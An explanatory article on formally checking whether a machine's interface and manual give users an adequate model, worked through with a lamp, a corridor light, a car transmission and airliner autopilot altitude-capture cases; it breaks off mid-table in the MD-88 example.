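# Formally checking whether an interface gives users an adequate model of a machine

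## What does it mean for an interface to give users an adequate model of a machine?

Researchers in the formal verification of human-automation interaction use mathematical descriptions of machines to calculate whether a machine's controls, displays and manual give users enough information to predict what it will do. The work began in the late 1990s, mostly on aircraft autopilots. It draws on human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and on formal methods, the part of computer science that describes systems mathematically and proves things about them.

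*Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) describes a reading lamp with a latch inside its switch. If the latch catches when someone presses the switch, current flows and the lamp comes on. If it does not catch, nothing happens. The user cannot see the latch, so she cannot know before pressing whether the press will work, and when the lamp stays dark she cannot tell a failed latch from a dead bulb or an unplugged cord. Her reasoning is sound and the lamp follows strict rules, but those rules depend partly on something she cannot see.

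Combéfis's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (2013), starts from accidents in which operators did not know what state a machine was in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a valve had stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed, and the operators ran the reactor as if it were in a different configuration. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with two kinds of beam, gave some patients lethal doses because of internal events that its operators could not see. Researchers call such events automation surprises, meaning that an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. They call it mode confusion when this happens because the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes.

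### State machines and the search through them

Studying this by calculation requires an exact description of the machine, usually a state machine. A state machine consists of a set of states, a set of events, a starting state and a rule δ for moving between states, where δ(q, σ) = q′ means that event σ takes the machine from state q to state q′. The lamp has the states OFF and ON, and pressing the switch takes it from OFF to ON if the latch catches. A machine is deterministic if the same event in the same state always has the same result. The lamp is deterministic as long as its state includes the condition of the latch. The user has to leave the latch out, and then pressing the switch in state OFF sometimes turns the lamp ON and sometimes leaves it OFF.

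Most machines have several parts that change. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, illustrates this with a light that has two switches. Each switch is a state machine with two states, up and down. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Because the switches determine whether the light is on, the system has four possible states.

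Suppose the switches are at opposite ends of a corridor, and a visitor who has only ever used the near one believes that the light is on exactly when that switch is up. The belief is true when both switches are down and the light is off. It stays true if someone then flips the near switch, because the light comes on. But if someone flips the far switch instead, the light comes on while the near switch is down, and the belief is false.

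This search covers only four states and two events, so anyone can do it by hand. In model checking, a program does the search, testing whether a stated property holds in every reachable state of a model. When the program finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. In the corridor example, the counterexample is a single flip of the far switch.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argued that the completeness of model checking is worth some loss of realism. A test pilot in a simulator behaves much more like an airline pilot than any state machine does, but simulated flights cover only a small fraction of what pilot and autopilot can do together. He reported that in the design of computer hardware and communication protocols, searching all of a simplified model generally finds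 more faults than testing part of the real system. He could extend this to machines with a person at the controls only by analogy, since the models in his own demonstration had at most fourteen states, and he recommended the method as an addition to experiments with pilots.

An analyst can also simplify a model safely by leaving out physical constraints, so that it permits sequences of events that could never happen in flight. If this looser model never violates a property of the form "such-and-such never happens", neither does the real machine, which can do less. If the search returns a counterexample, somebody has to decide whether those events could occur.

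### Machine, task, interface and user model

The visitor's belief about the corridor light is false, but it may still be good enough, depending on what she is trying to do. If she just wants to change the light from its current state, she needs to know only that flipping a switch will do it, and this is true of both switches in every state.

Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, a NASA technical memorandum, made this dependence part of the method. In their account, four things have to fit together when a person operates a machine: the machine's behaviour, the task, the interface through which the user acts on the machine and learns its state, and the user model, a formal description of what manuals and training have taught the user about the machine's responses.

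The example machine has five states and starts in state 1, where the user can trigger an event called α. If condition C1 is true, α takes the machine to state 2, and then it immediately moves to state 5 by itself. If C1 is false, α takes the machine to state 3, and then it moves to state 5 by itself, either directly or through state 4, depending on condition C2.

Suppose the task is to get the machine to state 5. Every path ends there, so the user model can consist of two states and one arrow, from 1 to 5 on α, and neither condition needs to appear in the manual or on the display. Now suppose the task is to reach state 5 by way of state 3. The user should trigger α only when C1 is false, so she has to know whether C1 is false before she acts. The two-state model is no longer adequate, even though the machine and the display are the same. Her model can still leave out C2 and state 4, because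 C2 determines only whether the machine passes through state 4, which makes no difference to the task.

Degani and colleagues call a user model adequate for a given task if, under all operating conditions, a user who follows the machine's progress through that model can carry out the task successfully. An adequate model can leave out most of the machine, but even a detailed model is inadequate if it lacks one detail the task requires. For larger machines, the analyst usually states the task by sorting the machine's states into specification classes, which are groups the user must be able to tell apart, such as "the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude" and "it will not". The analyst then checks for error states, in which the user model puts the machine in the wrong class, and blocking states, in which the machine can do something visible that the user model does not include.

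With the machine and the task fixed, the interface and the user model can each be adequate or inadequate, which gives four cases. This is how they come out when the task is to reach state 5 by way of state 3:

| | User model includes C1 | User model omits C1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Display shows C1** | The user triggers α only when C1 is false, and the task succeeds | The user sees an indicator but does not connect it with the path the machine will take |
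| **Display does not show C1** | The user knows that α is sometimes wrong but not when | The user expects α always to lead through state 3, and nothing on the display could correct her |

A user who knows about C1 but cannot see it needs an indicator, and the owner of the lamp is in much the same position. A user who believes that the machine always passes through state 3 also needs to be taught what the indicator means. Both mistakes look the same from outside because the user triggers α at the wrong moment, so an investigator could attribute either to human error. Degani and colleagues remark that the distinction between human error and inadequate interface design had remained blurred, and their scheme gives a way to draw it in a particular case.

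### What the check leaves out and what it assumes

This approach treats an interface as little more than a rule for how machine events appear to the user. The user can see some events individually. Others are masked, which means that the display shows only that one of a group has occurred. The rest are not shown at all. The check uses nothing else about the display. Barshi and colleagues point out that their model of the lamp contains nothing about its size, colour or materials, or about the shape and ergonomics of its switch. An indicator for C1 would therefore pass even if it were hard to read or placed behind the operator.

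Degani and colleagues saw this as filling a gap in human factors research on displays, which had mostly studied how well a display's format suits human perception and thinking, and much less often how the display relates to the machine behind it. Missing information is in one way a more basic fault than a poor format, because no layout can make up for it. But an interface that passes the check may still be poorly designed in other ways.

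The memorandum lists five assumptions:

- The machine's behaviour is given, and an analyst can describe it in a formal model.
- The machine is deterministic: in each internal state, its response to every user action or outside signal is unique.
- The analyst has a formal statement of the tasks.
- The controls are rich enough to let the user carry out every one of those tasks.
- The user knows how the machine responds, for instance from manuals and training, and an analyst can represent this knowledge formally.

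Determinism matters most for what the check can conclude. If the machine is deterministic, any behavior that looks random to the user must come from the interface or the user model, so the analyst knows to look there for the fix. The formal statement of the task is where an analyst can most easily make a mistake without noticing. If the analyst of the five-state machine had written "reach state 5" when the operators needed to pass through state 3, the check would have accepted the two-state model.

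### Where the method came from

Model checking was developed before it was applied to human-machine interaction. By 1986, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla had published a paper on automatically verifying finite-state systems. Much of the formal work on interfaces has examined the interface alone. According to Bolton and colleagues, Campos and Harrison proved that it is possible to move between any two of 54 interface states on a medical syringe pump. Such a proof is useful to a designer, but it doesn't include a model of the user, so it can't show whether the pump's behavior would surprise anyone.

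Researchers added users to the models in stages. In 1997 Leveson and her colleagues listed design features that tend to make operators lose track of modes, and Leveson and Palmer searched a specification of part of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot by hand for one of them. Butler and colleagues in 1998, and Sage and Johnson in 1999, wrote users' expectations as logical formulas and tested them by machine. Rushby found formulas too limited for expressing these expectations. A pilot who has armed altitude capture expects the aircraft to eventually reach the chosen altitude and hold it, unless she disarms the function on the way. The logics that model checkers use do not easily accommodate such exceptions. So in a paper presented in 1999 and published in 2002, he wrote the pilot's expectations as a second state machine and ran it in step with the one for the autopilot.

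Degani and Heymann were working on the same idea at the same time, and presented part of it at a symposium in Columbus, Ohio, in 1999. In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, they ask whether the information users receive about a machine, and the way the display presents it, enables them to do their tasks reliably. Rushby did not represent the task separately. For each example, he wrote a condition by hand that specified when the two state machines agreed. The 2000 memorandum represents the task separately and sketches a general procedure for any machine, task and user model, leaving the mathematics to a companion paper. The approach is still in use. The 2024 paper with the lamp, which Degani co-wrote, also applies it to the trim system of the Boeing 737 MAX.

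### The user model and what a person believes

Rushby called his second state machine a mental model, and many later papers do the same. In psychology, the term means a person's actual understanding of how something works. Rushby acknowledged the difference, writing that pilots may have different models and that nobody can know what they are. He thought it sufficient to test "plausible models and natural expectations", such as those that training materials suggest, because he wanted to find designs that invite error, not to learn about any particular pilot's psychology. Degani and colleagues took their user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction* (2011) even lists mental models among the things its software can generate, along with manuals and recovery procedures.

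Combéfis uses "mental model" for what is in the user's mind, which may change over time, and "conceptual model" for the model a program generates, a sort of perfect mental model that users ought to have. The terminology still varies. Barshi and colleagues use "user model" for what is in the operator's head, which people forget, relearn and sometimes revise completely because of what somebody else told them. Here, a user model describes what the interface, the manual and the training convey, and can be written down by an analyst, while a mental model is what one person believes at a given time.

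A user's actual mental model can differ greatly from the formal model that represents it. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and difficult for people to run. Kang (2024) also argues that conventional state machines cannot capture the vagueness of human thinking or the errors it causes, and proposes a version in which a user's belief about the current state can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

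If the user model is a faithful copy of the manual and the check finds a counterexample that could really happen, then even a user who has learned the manual by heart will mispredict the machine at that point. If the check finds no counterexample, the result covers only users who know the manual that well. A pilot who skimmed the chapter, or who learned the autopilot from a colleague, may be working from a different model that nobody has checked.

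## How does the check find the states where a user's prediction fails?

The check runs the machine model and the user model side by side. Whenever the machine model takes a step, the user model takes the step that a user who has memorized the manual would infer from the display. An analyst or a program follows every possible step and inspects each resulting combination of machine state and user-model state. This requires an exact account of what the user sees when something happens in the machine.

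### What the user sees of each event

In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani call an event observed if the interface shows it individually, masked if it shares one sign with the rest of its group, and unobserved if the interface gives no sign of it.

A driver who pushes her car's gear lever knows she has done so, so the push is an observed event. If a dashboard lamp blinked the same way at every automatic gear change, it would mask the changes, because she couldn't tell a change up from a change down. Real dashboards generally show less than that. Degani and Heymann (2007) point out in *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* that a modern car in drive changes gears without any sign to the driver, so these changes are unobserved.

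Strictly speaking, a display shows only the result of an event, such as a lit mode indicator. The projection function Π maps each machine event to what the user sees. If σ is an observed event, Π(σ) = σ. If σ is masked, Π(σ) is the shared label of its group. If σ is unobserved, Π(σ) = ε, the empty event, in which the user sees nothing happen.

The analyst can apply the projection to a whole sequence of events by replacing each masked event with its group label and deleting the unobserved events. Different sequences may then become identical. If μ is unobserved, "σ" and "μ, then σ" both look like σ, so a user who has seen σ cannot know whether μ came before it.

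Heymann and Degani use such sequences to define when a user model is correct. For any series of signs the user might have seen, all the states the machine could have reached while producing exactly those signs must lie in one specification class, and the user model must give that class. If those states fall in different classes, the user cannot know which class the machine is in.

Testing this condition one sequence at a time would never finish, because a machine can run for any length of time and so has infinitely many possible sequences. The composite model reduces this to a finite test.

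### Running the two models in step

Each state of the composite model is a pair (q, p), where q is a state of the machine model and p is a state of the user model. Suppose the machine is in state q and event σ would take it to state q′. The effect on the pair depends on how the interface treats σ:

| Kind of event | What the user sees | Step in the composite model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | σ itself | The user model follows its own σ arrow from p to p′, and the pair becomes (q′, p′) |
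| Masked | The group label Π(σ) | The user model follows its arrow for Π(σ) from p to p′, and the pair becomes (q′, p′) |
| Unobserved | Nothing | The user model stays where it is, and the pair becomes (q′, p) |

The search begins a list with the pair of starting states. For each pair on the list, it applies the matching rule for every event that can occur in the pair's machine state, and adds the resulting pair if it is new. It also checks each pair for two faults. A pair is an error state if the user model gives the wrong class, and a blocking state if the user model has no arrow for an event that the interface shows, individually or as part of a group. The interface and the user model pass if the search finds no error or blocking states.

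When the check finds a blocking state, Degani and colleagues conclude that the user model is an incorrect abstraction of the machine, whatever the user is trying to do. An error state, however, depends on the specification classes, so it may disappear if the analyst decides that the task requires fewer distinctions.

The error test compares the two models after an event, but it also finds wrong predictions made before the event, because the user model's arrows determine in advance what the user expects. If pushing the gear lever leads to an error state, the driver was wrong about what the push would do before she made it.

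This reasoning assumes that the user model has only one arrow for each event in each state. If it has two arrows for the same event, leading to different specification classes, the user can't tell which class to expect. Degani and colleagues treat this as a failure too, and call such a user model "too coarse" for the task. Degani and Heymann explain that two arrows into the same class do no harm, because the user has to track only the classes. In their example, an event may or may not change the machine's mode, but both modes belong to the same class, so the user still predicts the class correctly.

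### A five-state example

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2008) demonstrates the check on a machine with five states (1 to 5) and a user model with three (A, B and C). This is not the machine with conditions C1 and C2. The interface shows the events α, β, γ and δ and hides a fifth event, μ. (Here δ is an event, not the rule δ for moving between states.) The user has to know whether the machine is in a legal or an illegal state. State 1, where the machine starts, is legal and state 4 is illegal. In the user model, A and B both count as legal.

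The search starts from the pair 1A. In the machine, δ leads from state 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, and from 5 back to 1. In the user model, δ leads from A to B and from B back to A. The user sees every δ, so she takes one step in her model each time:

| Number of δ events so far | Machine state | User-model state | What can go wrong from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | |
| 1 | 3 | B | |
| 2 | 5 | A | |
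| 3 | 1 | B | α leads to the error state 4B |
| 4 | 3 | A | Blocking state: the machine can produce β, and A has no arrow for it |
| 5 | 5 | B | |
| 6 | 1 | A | |

The machine's loop has three steps and the user model's has two, so after three δ events the machine is back in its starting state but the user model is in B instead of A.

Suppose α happens at this point. The machine moves from state 1 to state 4, which is illegal. The user model's α arrow from B leads back to B, so the user believes the machine is still in a legal state. The pair 4B is therefore an error state. Nothing on the display could have alerted her, because she saw all four events and followed her model correctly after each one. The failure does not involve the hidden event μ.

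If a fourth δ happens instead of α, the pair becomes 3A. The user model still gives the right class, so this is not an error state. But the machine can now produce β, and the user model has no arrow for β in state A. If β occurs, the user cannot follow the model any further, but she can at least see that something is wrong, unlike the user in 4B.

No label for B can be right in both 1B and 4B, because the search reaches both pairs and states 1 and 4 belong to different classes. Relabelling B as illegal would make the user model give the right class in 4B but the wrong one in 1B, one event earlier, when the machine is in its legal starting state. Relabelling also doesn't add the arrow missing in 3A. The designer has to change the user model's states or arrows, which may make the model longer.

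The machine's five states and the user model's three could form 15 pairs, but the full composite model contains only 11. One missing pair, 4A, would be another error state, since state 4 is illegal and A counts as legal. It does not count against the interface because no sequence of events leads to it. An analyst who compared the two models state by state without running them might have reported it as a fault.

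### A car transmission

Heymann and Degani apply the same check to a simplified transmission proposed for a vehicle. The driver pushes a lever up or down to select low, medium or high speed. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between torque modes, depending on torque, throttle, and engine and road speeds. Low has three torque modes (L1, L2 and L3), medium has two (M1 and M2) and high has three (H1, H2 and H3), which makes eight machine states, with 18 transitions among them. The four kinds of event are pushing the lever up (β), pushing it down (ρ), an automatic shift to a higher torque mode (δ) and an automatic shift to a lower one (γ). The transmission starts in L1.

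The driver needs to know which speed the transmission is in and which it will enter next, so the three speeds are the specification classes. She does not need to know the torque mode for its own sake. But pushing the lever up shifts the transmission to medium from L1 or L2 and to high from L3.

A simple design would show the driver nothing about the torque modes. She would know only her own lever pushes, and the user model would have three states, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. The search starts from the pair (L1, LOW). Automatic shifts that the driver can't see take the machine to L2 and then L3, so the pair becomes (L2, LOW) and then (L3, LOW). A push up leads to medium from the first two pairs and to high from the third. In the user model, the same push from LOW can therefore lead to two different classes.

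Printing only one of the outcomes in the manual would not fix this. If the manual gives MEDIUM, the driver is wrong whenever she pushes the lever from L3, and if it gives HIGH, she is wrong the first time she pushes it from L1. A longer manual would not help either, because she sees only the push and not the automatic shifts before it. One push, one automatic shift followed by a push, and two automatic shifts followed by a push all look the same to her, but the first two leave the transmission in medium and the third leaves it in high. No user model can separate sequences that look identical on the display, so the remedy has to include a change to the display. A gear indicator that lit up after the push would show her which gear she had ended up in, but she would still have pushed the lever without knowing which speed would follow.

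The driver can correctly predict the result of every other lever push. Pushing up from medium always leads to high, pushing down from medium always leads to low, and pushing down from high always leads to medium. Pushing up from M1 and from M2 leads to different torque modes of high. The driver cannot tell which mode she is in, but her prediction holds because both belong to the same class.

Heymann and Degani then test a more detailed interface that shows the automatic shifts as well as the lever pushes. Its user model splits LOW into LOW-1, where a push up leads to MEDIUM, and LOW-2, where it leads to HIGH. This seems to resolve the ambiguity that made the simpler design fail, and an engineer might well approve it after trying a few shifts.

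The search finds an error after two events. The transmission starts in L1 and the user model in LOW-1. An automatic shift takes the transmission to L2 and the user model to LOW-2. The driver then pushes the lever up, which takes the transmission to M1, a medium-speed state, and the user model to HIGH. The pair (M1, HIGH) is an error state.

This time the fault is in the user model, which puts the driver in LOW-2 one shift too early. The display shows every event, and no other sequence of events looks the same as an automatic shift followed by a push up. Someone with a complete description of the transmission could therefore work out from the display that it was in M1. The designer can keep the display and rewrite the manual, along with any mode labels taken from it. Heymann and Degani compute the smallest user model that passes the check, and it keeps all three torque modes of low separate.

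### Why the search ends

A driver can keep shifting for as long as the car runs, so the transmission has infinitely many possible sequences of events. The search is still finite because what can happen next depends only on the current pair. If two sequences lead to the same pair, the same events can follow both with the same results, so the search has to examine each pair only once.

A machine model with m states and a user model with n states have at most m × n pairs. For the transmission with the more generous interface, that is 8 × 4 = 32. At each pair, the search follows the transitions that leave the machine state, so with 18 machine transitions and four user-model states it follows at most 18 × 4 = 72 steps. One of those steps leads to (M1, HIGH). The search can record how it first reached each pair, and tracing that record from (M1, HIGH) back to the start gives the counterexample,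 an automatic shift and then a push up.

When a check takes a lot of computation, the cause is usually the size of the machine model rather than the multiplication of m by n. Every independent part multiplies the machine's number of states. The corridor light with two switches has four states, and a machine with twenty such switches would have 1,048,576. By comparison, a machine with 1,000 states and a user model with 100 would have at most 100,000 pairs, which is little work for a computer. Heymann and Degani call the transmission's figures tiny compared with "industrial size" situations. Degani and Heymann note that a program does not have to build the composite model in full before looking for faults. It can generate the pairs one by one and stop at the first failure, but to establish that there is no failure, it has to account for every reachable pair.

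### What a pass proves

If the search ends without finding an error state or a blocking state, the analyst has proved that a user who knows the manual by heart, starts in step with the machine, and notices every sign the interface gives will always know which specification class the machine is in. If the user model also allows only one possible next class for each command, she knows which class the command will lead to before she gives it.

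The search begins with the machine and the user model in their starting states, so its result does not automatically cover a driver who takes over from somebody else with the engine running, or one who looked away during an automatic shift. If the display keeps the current mode lit, she can quickly find the matching state in the user model again, but if it only blinks when an event occurs, she may continue to have the wrong state in mind.

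The models also represent the order of events but not how long they last. An indicator that lights up for a tenth of a second counts as an observed event, just like one that stays on for a minute. Heymann and Degani left timed systems, and systems that mix continuous change with discrete events, to future research.

A user model that passes the check may still be a poor one to learn. If a machine is deterministic, the designer can always get a pass by displaying every event and printing the entire machine model in the manual. The user can then predict every next state, provided she can keep track of them all. For the transmission, she would have to learn eight states and 18 transitions. Some drivers might manage that, but Heymann and Degani call this solution impractical for larger machines. They also warn against designing by repeatedly proposing an interface, checking it, and proposing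 another when the check finds an error. Each round takes effort, the designer may never reach a correct interface, and a correct one may be more complicated than necessary.

Neither the test for error states nor the test for blocking states can detect that a manual offers a command the machine cannot carry out. In the composite model the machine always moves first and the user model responds, so the search never follows a user-model arrow that the machine cannot match. Suppose the manual tells the driver that she can push the lever up from high to reach a still higher speed, but the machine model has no such transition. The search never tries that arrow, so it finds no error state or blocking state. In their 2007 paper, Degani and Heymann added a test for augmenting states, which are states where the user model offers a command that the machine cannot carry out. They report that such states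 puzzle users and have contributed to operational errors. The later property of full control excludes these states by definition, because it requires the user model to list exactly the available commands.

The proof also applies to the model of the machine, not directly to the machine. Bolton and colleagues describe formal verification as proving things about an "appropriately scaled model" of a system, and somebody has to judge what scale is appropriate. If the transmission had a ninth state that the engineers left out of the model, the search could not visit it, and a pass would not show whether predictions fail there. Failures are easier to confirm on the machine itself. The counterexample for the two-part LOW display is a sequence of two events, so an engineer who doubts it can drive the vehicle, wait for one automatic shift in low speed and push the lever up.

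## What did the check find in aircraft autopilots?

Two early cases concern the same manoeuvre, in which an autopilot levels an aircraft off at a chosen altitude. Air traffic controllers assign altitudes to keep aircraft apart, so an aircraft that climbs through its assigned altitude may enter airspace reserved for another aircraft. Pilots call this an altitude bust. When it happens because the autopilot has dropped its instruction to level off, they call it "killing the capture".

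### An autopilot and its training manual

Degani and colleagues studied the autopilot of an unnamed modern airliner. An aircraft manufacturer gave them simulator time and engineering help, and they built the machine model from a long series of simulated flights. They took the user model from the training manuals and added a few responses that the manuals left out but a careful reader could deduce.

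The pilot turns a dial to set a target altitude, which appears in a window on the control panel. She can then choose between two modes. In Change Level mode, the aircraft flies to the target altitude, whether that is above or below it. In Vertical Speed mode, it climbs or descends at a rate she has chosen, and levels off at the target only if the aircraft is moving toward that altitude. If it is moving away from the target, it keeps climbing or descending without limit.

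As the aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode, which levels the aircraft off, and then to Hold Altitude. The cockpit display shows the current mode, but it looks the same whether or not a Vertical Speed climb will end at the target. The pilot has to work that out by comparing the aircraft's altitude with the window. Degani and colleagues report that many pilots did not know this, and that some were surprised when the aircraft failed to level off.

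The pilot had to know at every moment whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude in the window. The machine model had six states, because Vertical Speed and Hold Altitude each had two versions that the display did not distinguish. When Degani and colleagues ran it in step with the user model, they found two places where the same pilot action could lead to the aircraft levelling off at that altitude or not.

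One ambiguity arises when the aircraft is holding an altitude and the pilot, having already dialled in a new one, moves the vertical speed wheel. The aircraft will level off at the new altitude only if she moved the wheel in that direction. She can see both settings, so she can resolve this ambiguity if she knows the rule. The other arises when she turns the altitude dial during Capture, and the cockpit does not give her the information she needs to resolve it.

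### The capture-start altitude

Turning the dial during Capture puts the autopilot back into Vertical Speed. According to the manual, the usual rule then applies, so if the new altitude is behind the aircraft, the aircraft will not level off. But the simulated flights showed that the autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which it entered Capture, known as the capture-start altitude, rather than with the aircraft's current altitude.

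Degani and Heymann illustrate this with an aircraft climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet that enters Capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to go back down. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If she sets 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing at its current rate and goes through 9,000.

The altitude at which the autopilot starts levelling off varies from one climb to the next. Under Degani and colleagues' condition for entering Capture, the manoeuvre begins at a distance d = v²/2a below the target, where v is the climb rate and a is the vertical acceleration the autopilot uses to level off. An aircraft that climbs twice as fast therefore starts levelling off four times as far below its target.

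Suppose two aircraft of this type are climbing to 9,000 feet, one twice as fast as the other. The faster one enters Capture at 7,000 feet and the slower one at 8,500 feet. As each passes 8,600 feet, its pilot turns the dial to 8,000. The faster aircraft descends and levels off, because 8,000 is above the altitude where it entered Capture. The slower one entered Capture above 8,000, so it climbs without limit.

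The two pilots did the same thing at the same altitude, and their displays matched. Both aircraft follow the same curve once they are in Capture, so at 8,600 feet they are climbing at the same rate, in the same mode and towards the same target. The only remaining difference is the climb rate each pilot selected earlier. To use it, a pilot would have to know the formula and work out the capture-start altitude in her head.

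### Why a better manual is not enough

According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the pilots' ground and flight training covered the capture-start rule at the time. If an airline added it, a pilot would know that the outcome depends on the capture-start altitude, but she would still not know what that altitude was. The autopilot starts the capture without warning, and the display does not keep the altitude afterwards, so she would have to watch for the mode change and read the altimeter at that instant.

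The rewritten manual would therefore correct the user model but leave the interface inadequate. This conclusion depends on a judgement about people as well as on the two models, since the pilot can see both the mode change and the altimeter. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, thought that a pilot could use the two together only in theory, and that doing so did not fit the real responsibilities of flying an aircraft.

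Rushby repeated the analysis with Murφ, a model checker that David Dill's group at Stanford wrote. He had to include altitude in the model because this autopilot's behaviour depends on how various altitudes compare. A crude version was enough, with eleven altitude levels and an aircraft that moves one level at a time. The program explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second.

He tried two user models. One came from the manual. The other, which he called a "folk model", was his guess at what pilots might pick up from ordinary flights, in which the aircraft usually does go to the newly set altitude. A pilot with the folk model believes that an aircraft in Capture will always go to whatever altitude is in the window. Murφ found a counterexample to each:

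| New altitude, set while climbing in Capture | What the aircraft does | Prediction from the manual | Prediction from the folk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the aircraft | Levels off there | Levels off there | Levels off there |
| Below the aircraft but above the capture-start altitude | Descends and levels off there | Climbs without limit | Descends and levels off there |
| Below the capture-start altitude | Climbs without limit | Climbs without limit | Descends and levels off there |

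The manual and the folk model fail in opposite directions. Rushby concluded that no compromise between them could avoid both failures, because the correct answer depends on a figure the pilot does not have. He took his account of the autopilot from Degani and his colleagues, so his result supports their reasoning about its rules but is not independent evidence that the real autopilot follows those rules.

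Degani and colleagues also describe a trap that their check does not count as a fault. A pilot who turns the altitude dial in Change Level can rely on the aircraft to level off at the new altitude, whatever it is. Once the autopilot has automatically switched from Change Level to Capture, the same turn puts it into Vertical Speed, and the aircraft may not level off. The manual covers the change of mode, so there is no formal discrepancy, but whether the aircraft levels off can depend on whether the pilot turns the dial a second before or a second after the switch to Capture.

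### The incident report

Degani and his colleagues cited a June 1989 report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's incident-reporting scheme for pilots, as evidence that the problem occurred in service. The crew had just passed 26,500 feet on a climb to 27,000 when a controller in Memphis cleared them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture when the first officer set 24,000 in the window. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, with no altitude warning, and neither pilot noticed. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude, and the captain immediately began to descend.

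Degani and Heymann write that killing the capture is "exactly what happened" in this incident, and they are right about what the aircraft did. The report does not give the altitude at which Capture began. If Capture had begun more than 3,000 feet below the target, the new altitude of 24,000 feet would have been above that starting point, and by the autopilot's rule the aircraft would have descended to 24,000. It climbed instead, so if the machine model is right, Capture must have begun above 24,000 feet.

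That puts the incident in the last row of the table, where the manual's prediction is correct. A pilot who knew the manual would have expected the aircraft to keep climbing. The manual is wrong about altitudes between the start of the capture and the aircraft's current altitude, such as 8,000 feet in the example of the climb to 9,000, and the incident did not involve one of those. So the report is evidence that the autopilot cancels the capture after a reset to an altitude far behind the aircraft, but it does not confirm the mismatch between the manual and the autopilot.

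The folk model fits the incident better. A crew who believed the aircraft would go to the altitude in the window would have set 24,000 and waited for the descent, and Rushby offers the report as an example of the surprise his counterexample predicts. But the report does not record what either pilot expected. The first officer may have known that turning the dial would not start a descent, intended to start one by hand, and become distracted. The captain said they didn't notice because the climb rate was slight. At 300 feet per minute, the aircraft would have taken five minutes to climb from 27,000 to 28,500 feet, and a crew can go that long without checking an altimeter for reasons unrelated to their model of the autopilot.

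One report cannot show how common the problem was either. The Aviation Safety Reporting System warns that its reports are voluntary and not a random sample. The several thousand altitude deviations reported to it each year could be more than half of all that occur or only a small fraction. Degani and colleagues found several reports of crews who had reset the altitude during Capture on this autopilot, but they reproduce only this one. A report of an aircraft that unexpectedly turned back and levelled off would have matched their finding more closely, but such an event may be less likely to be reported because the aircraft ends up at the altitude the controller asked for.

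The argument that the interface is inadequate rests only on the machine model and the fact that the display does not show the capture-start altitude, not on the incident. Degani and Heymann note that some pilots who experience these surprises blame their own inattention, while others record a malfunction and ask a mechanic to fix the autopilot, which then passes every test.

The crew called the behaviour a design flaw and proposed that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agreed that the design was flawed. He thought their change would prevent the altitude bust but would still leave the autopilot without a simple and accurate user model. He suggested two others:

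- **A light beside the altitude window.** It would be lit whenever the aircraft was going to level off. Like the gear indicator in the car transmission, it would inform the pilot only after she had turned the dial, but in the 1989 incident that would have been early enough.
- **A different response to the dial.** Turning it during Capture would put the autopilot into Change Level instead of Vertical Speed. The aircraft would then always go to the altitude in the window, so the folk model would be correct and the capture-start altitude would no longer matter.

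### The MD-88 and its two capture modes

The MD-88's autopilot can also cancel an altitude capture, but for a different reason. Everett Palmer of NASA described a case from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. It was one of five altitude deviations he reported from the study.

This autopilot has a pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs, and a separate capture setting, which determines whether it levels off at the altitude the pilot has dialled in. Once the pilot arms the capture setting, she can switch between two climbing modes, one that keeps a chosen climb rate and one that keeps a chosen airspeed, and the aircraft will still level off. But when the aircraft gets close to the target altitude, the autopilot automatically changes the pitch mode to Altitude Capture, which flies the level-off, and disarms the capture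 setting. If the pilot then selects a climbing mode, Altitude Capture ends and, because the capture setting is already off, the aircraft keeps climbing past the target altitude without levelling off.

In the simulator, the captain set a target altitude of 5,000 feet, which armed the capture setting. At about 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot changed to Altitude Capture. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot into Vertical Speed. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." After he pressed the Altitude Hold button, the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

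Rushby described this autopilot with two state variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be Vertical Speed, Indicated Air Speed, Altitude Capture or Altitude Hold, and the other is whether the capture setting is armed. Six events can change them. The pilot can select Vertical Speed, Indicated Air Speed or Altitude Hold, or press the capture button, and the aircraft can come near the target altitude or reach it. He left out the numeric altitude because it affects the modes only through the last two events.

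His user model has a single variable, which records whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will level off. Pressing the capture button switches the belief on or off, and arriving at the target switches it off. Nothing else affects it. The model therefore leaves out the Altitude Capture pitch mode. Rushby did not regard this as a fault in itself, since a pilot may know that the mode exists and treat it as a detail of how the autopilot carries out the capture.

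The real aircraft will level off if the capture setting is armed or the pitch mode is Altitude Capture. So the two models agree when the following condition, called an invariant because it must hold in every reachable state, is true:

believes it will level off = (capture armed OR pitch mode is Altitude Capture)

Murφ found a violation after three events, in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer:

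| Event | Pitch mode | Capture setting | Will the aircraft level off? | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical Speed | Off | No | No |
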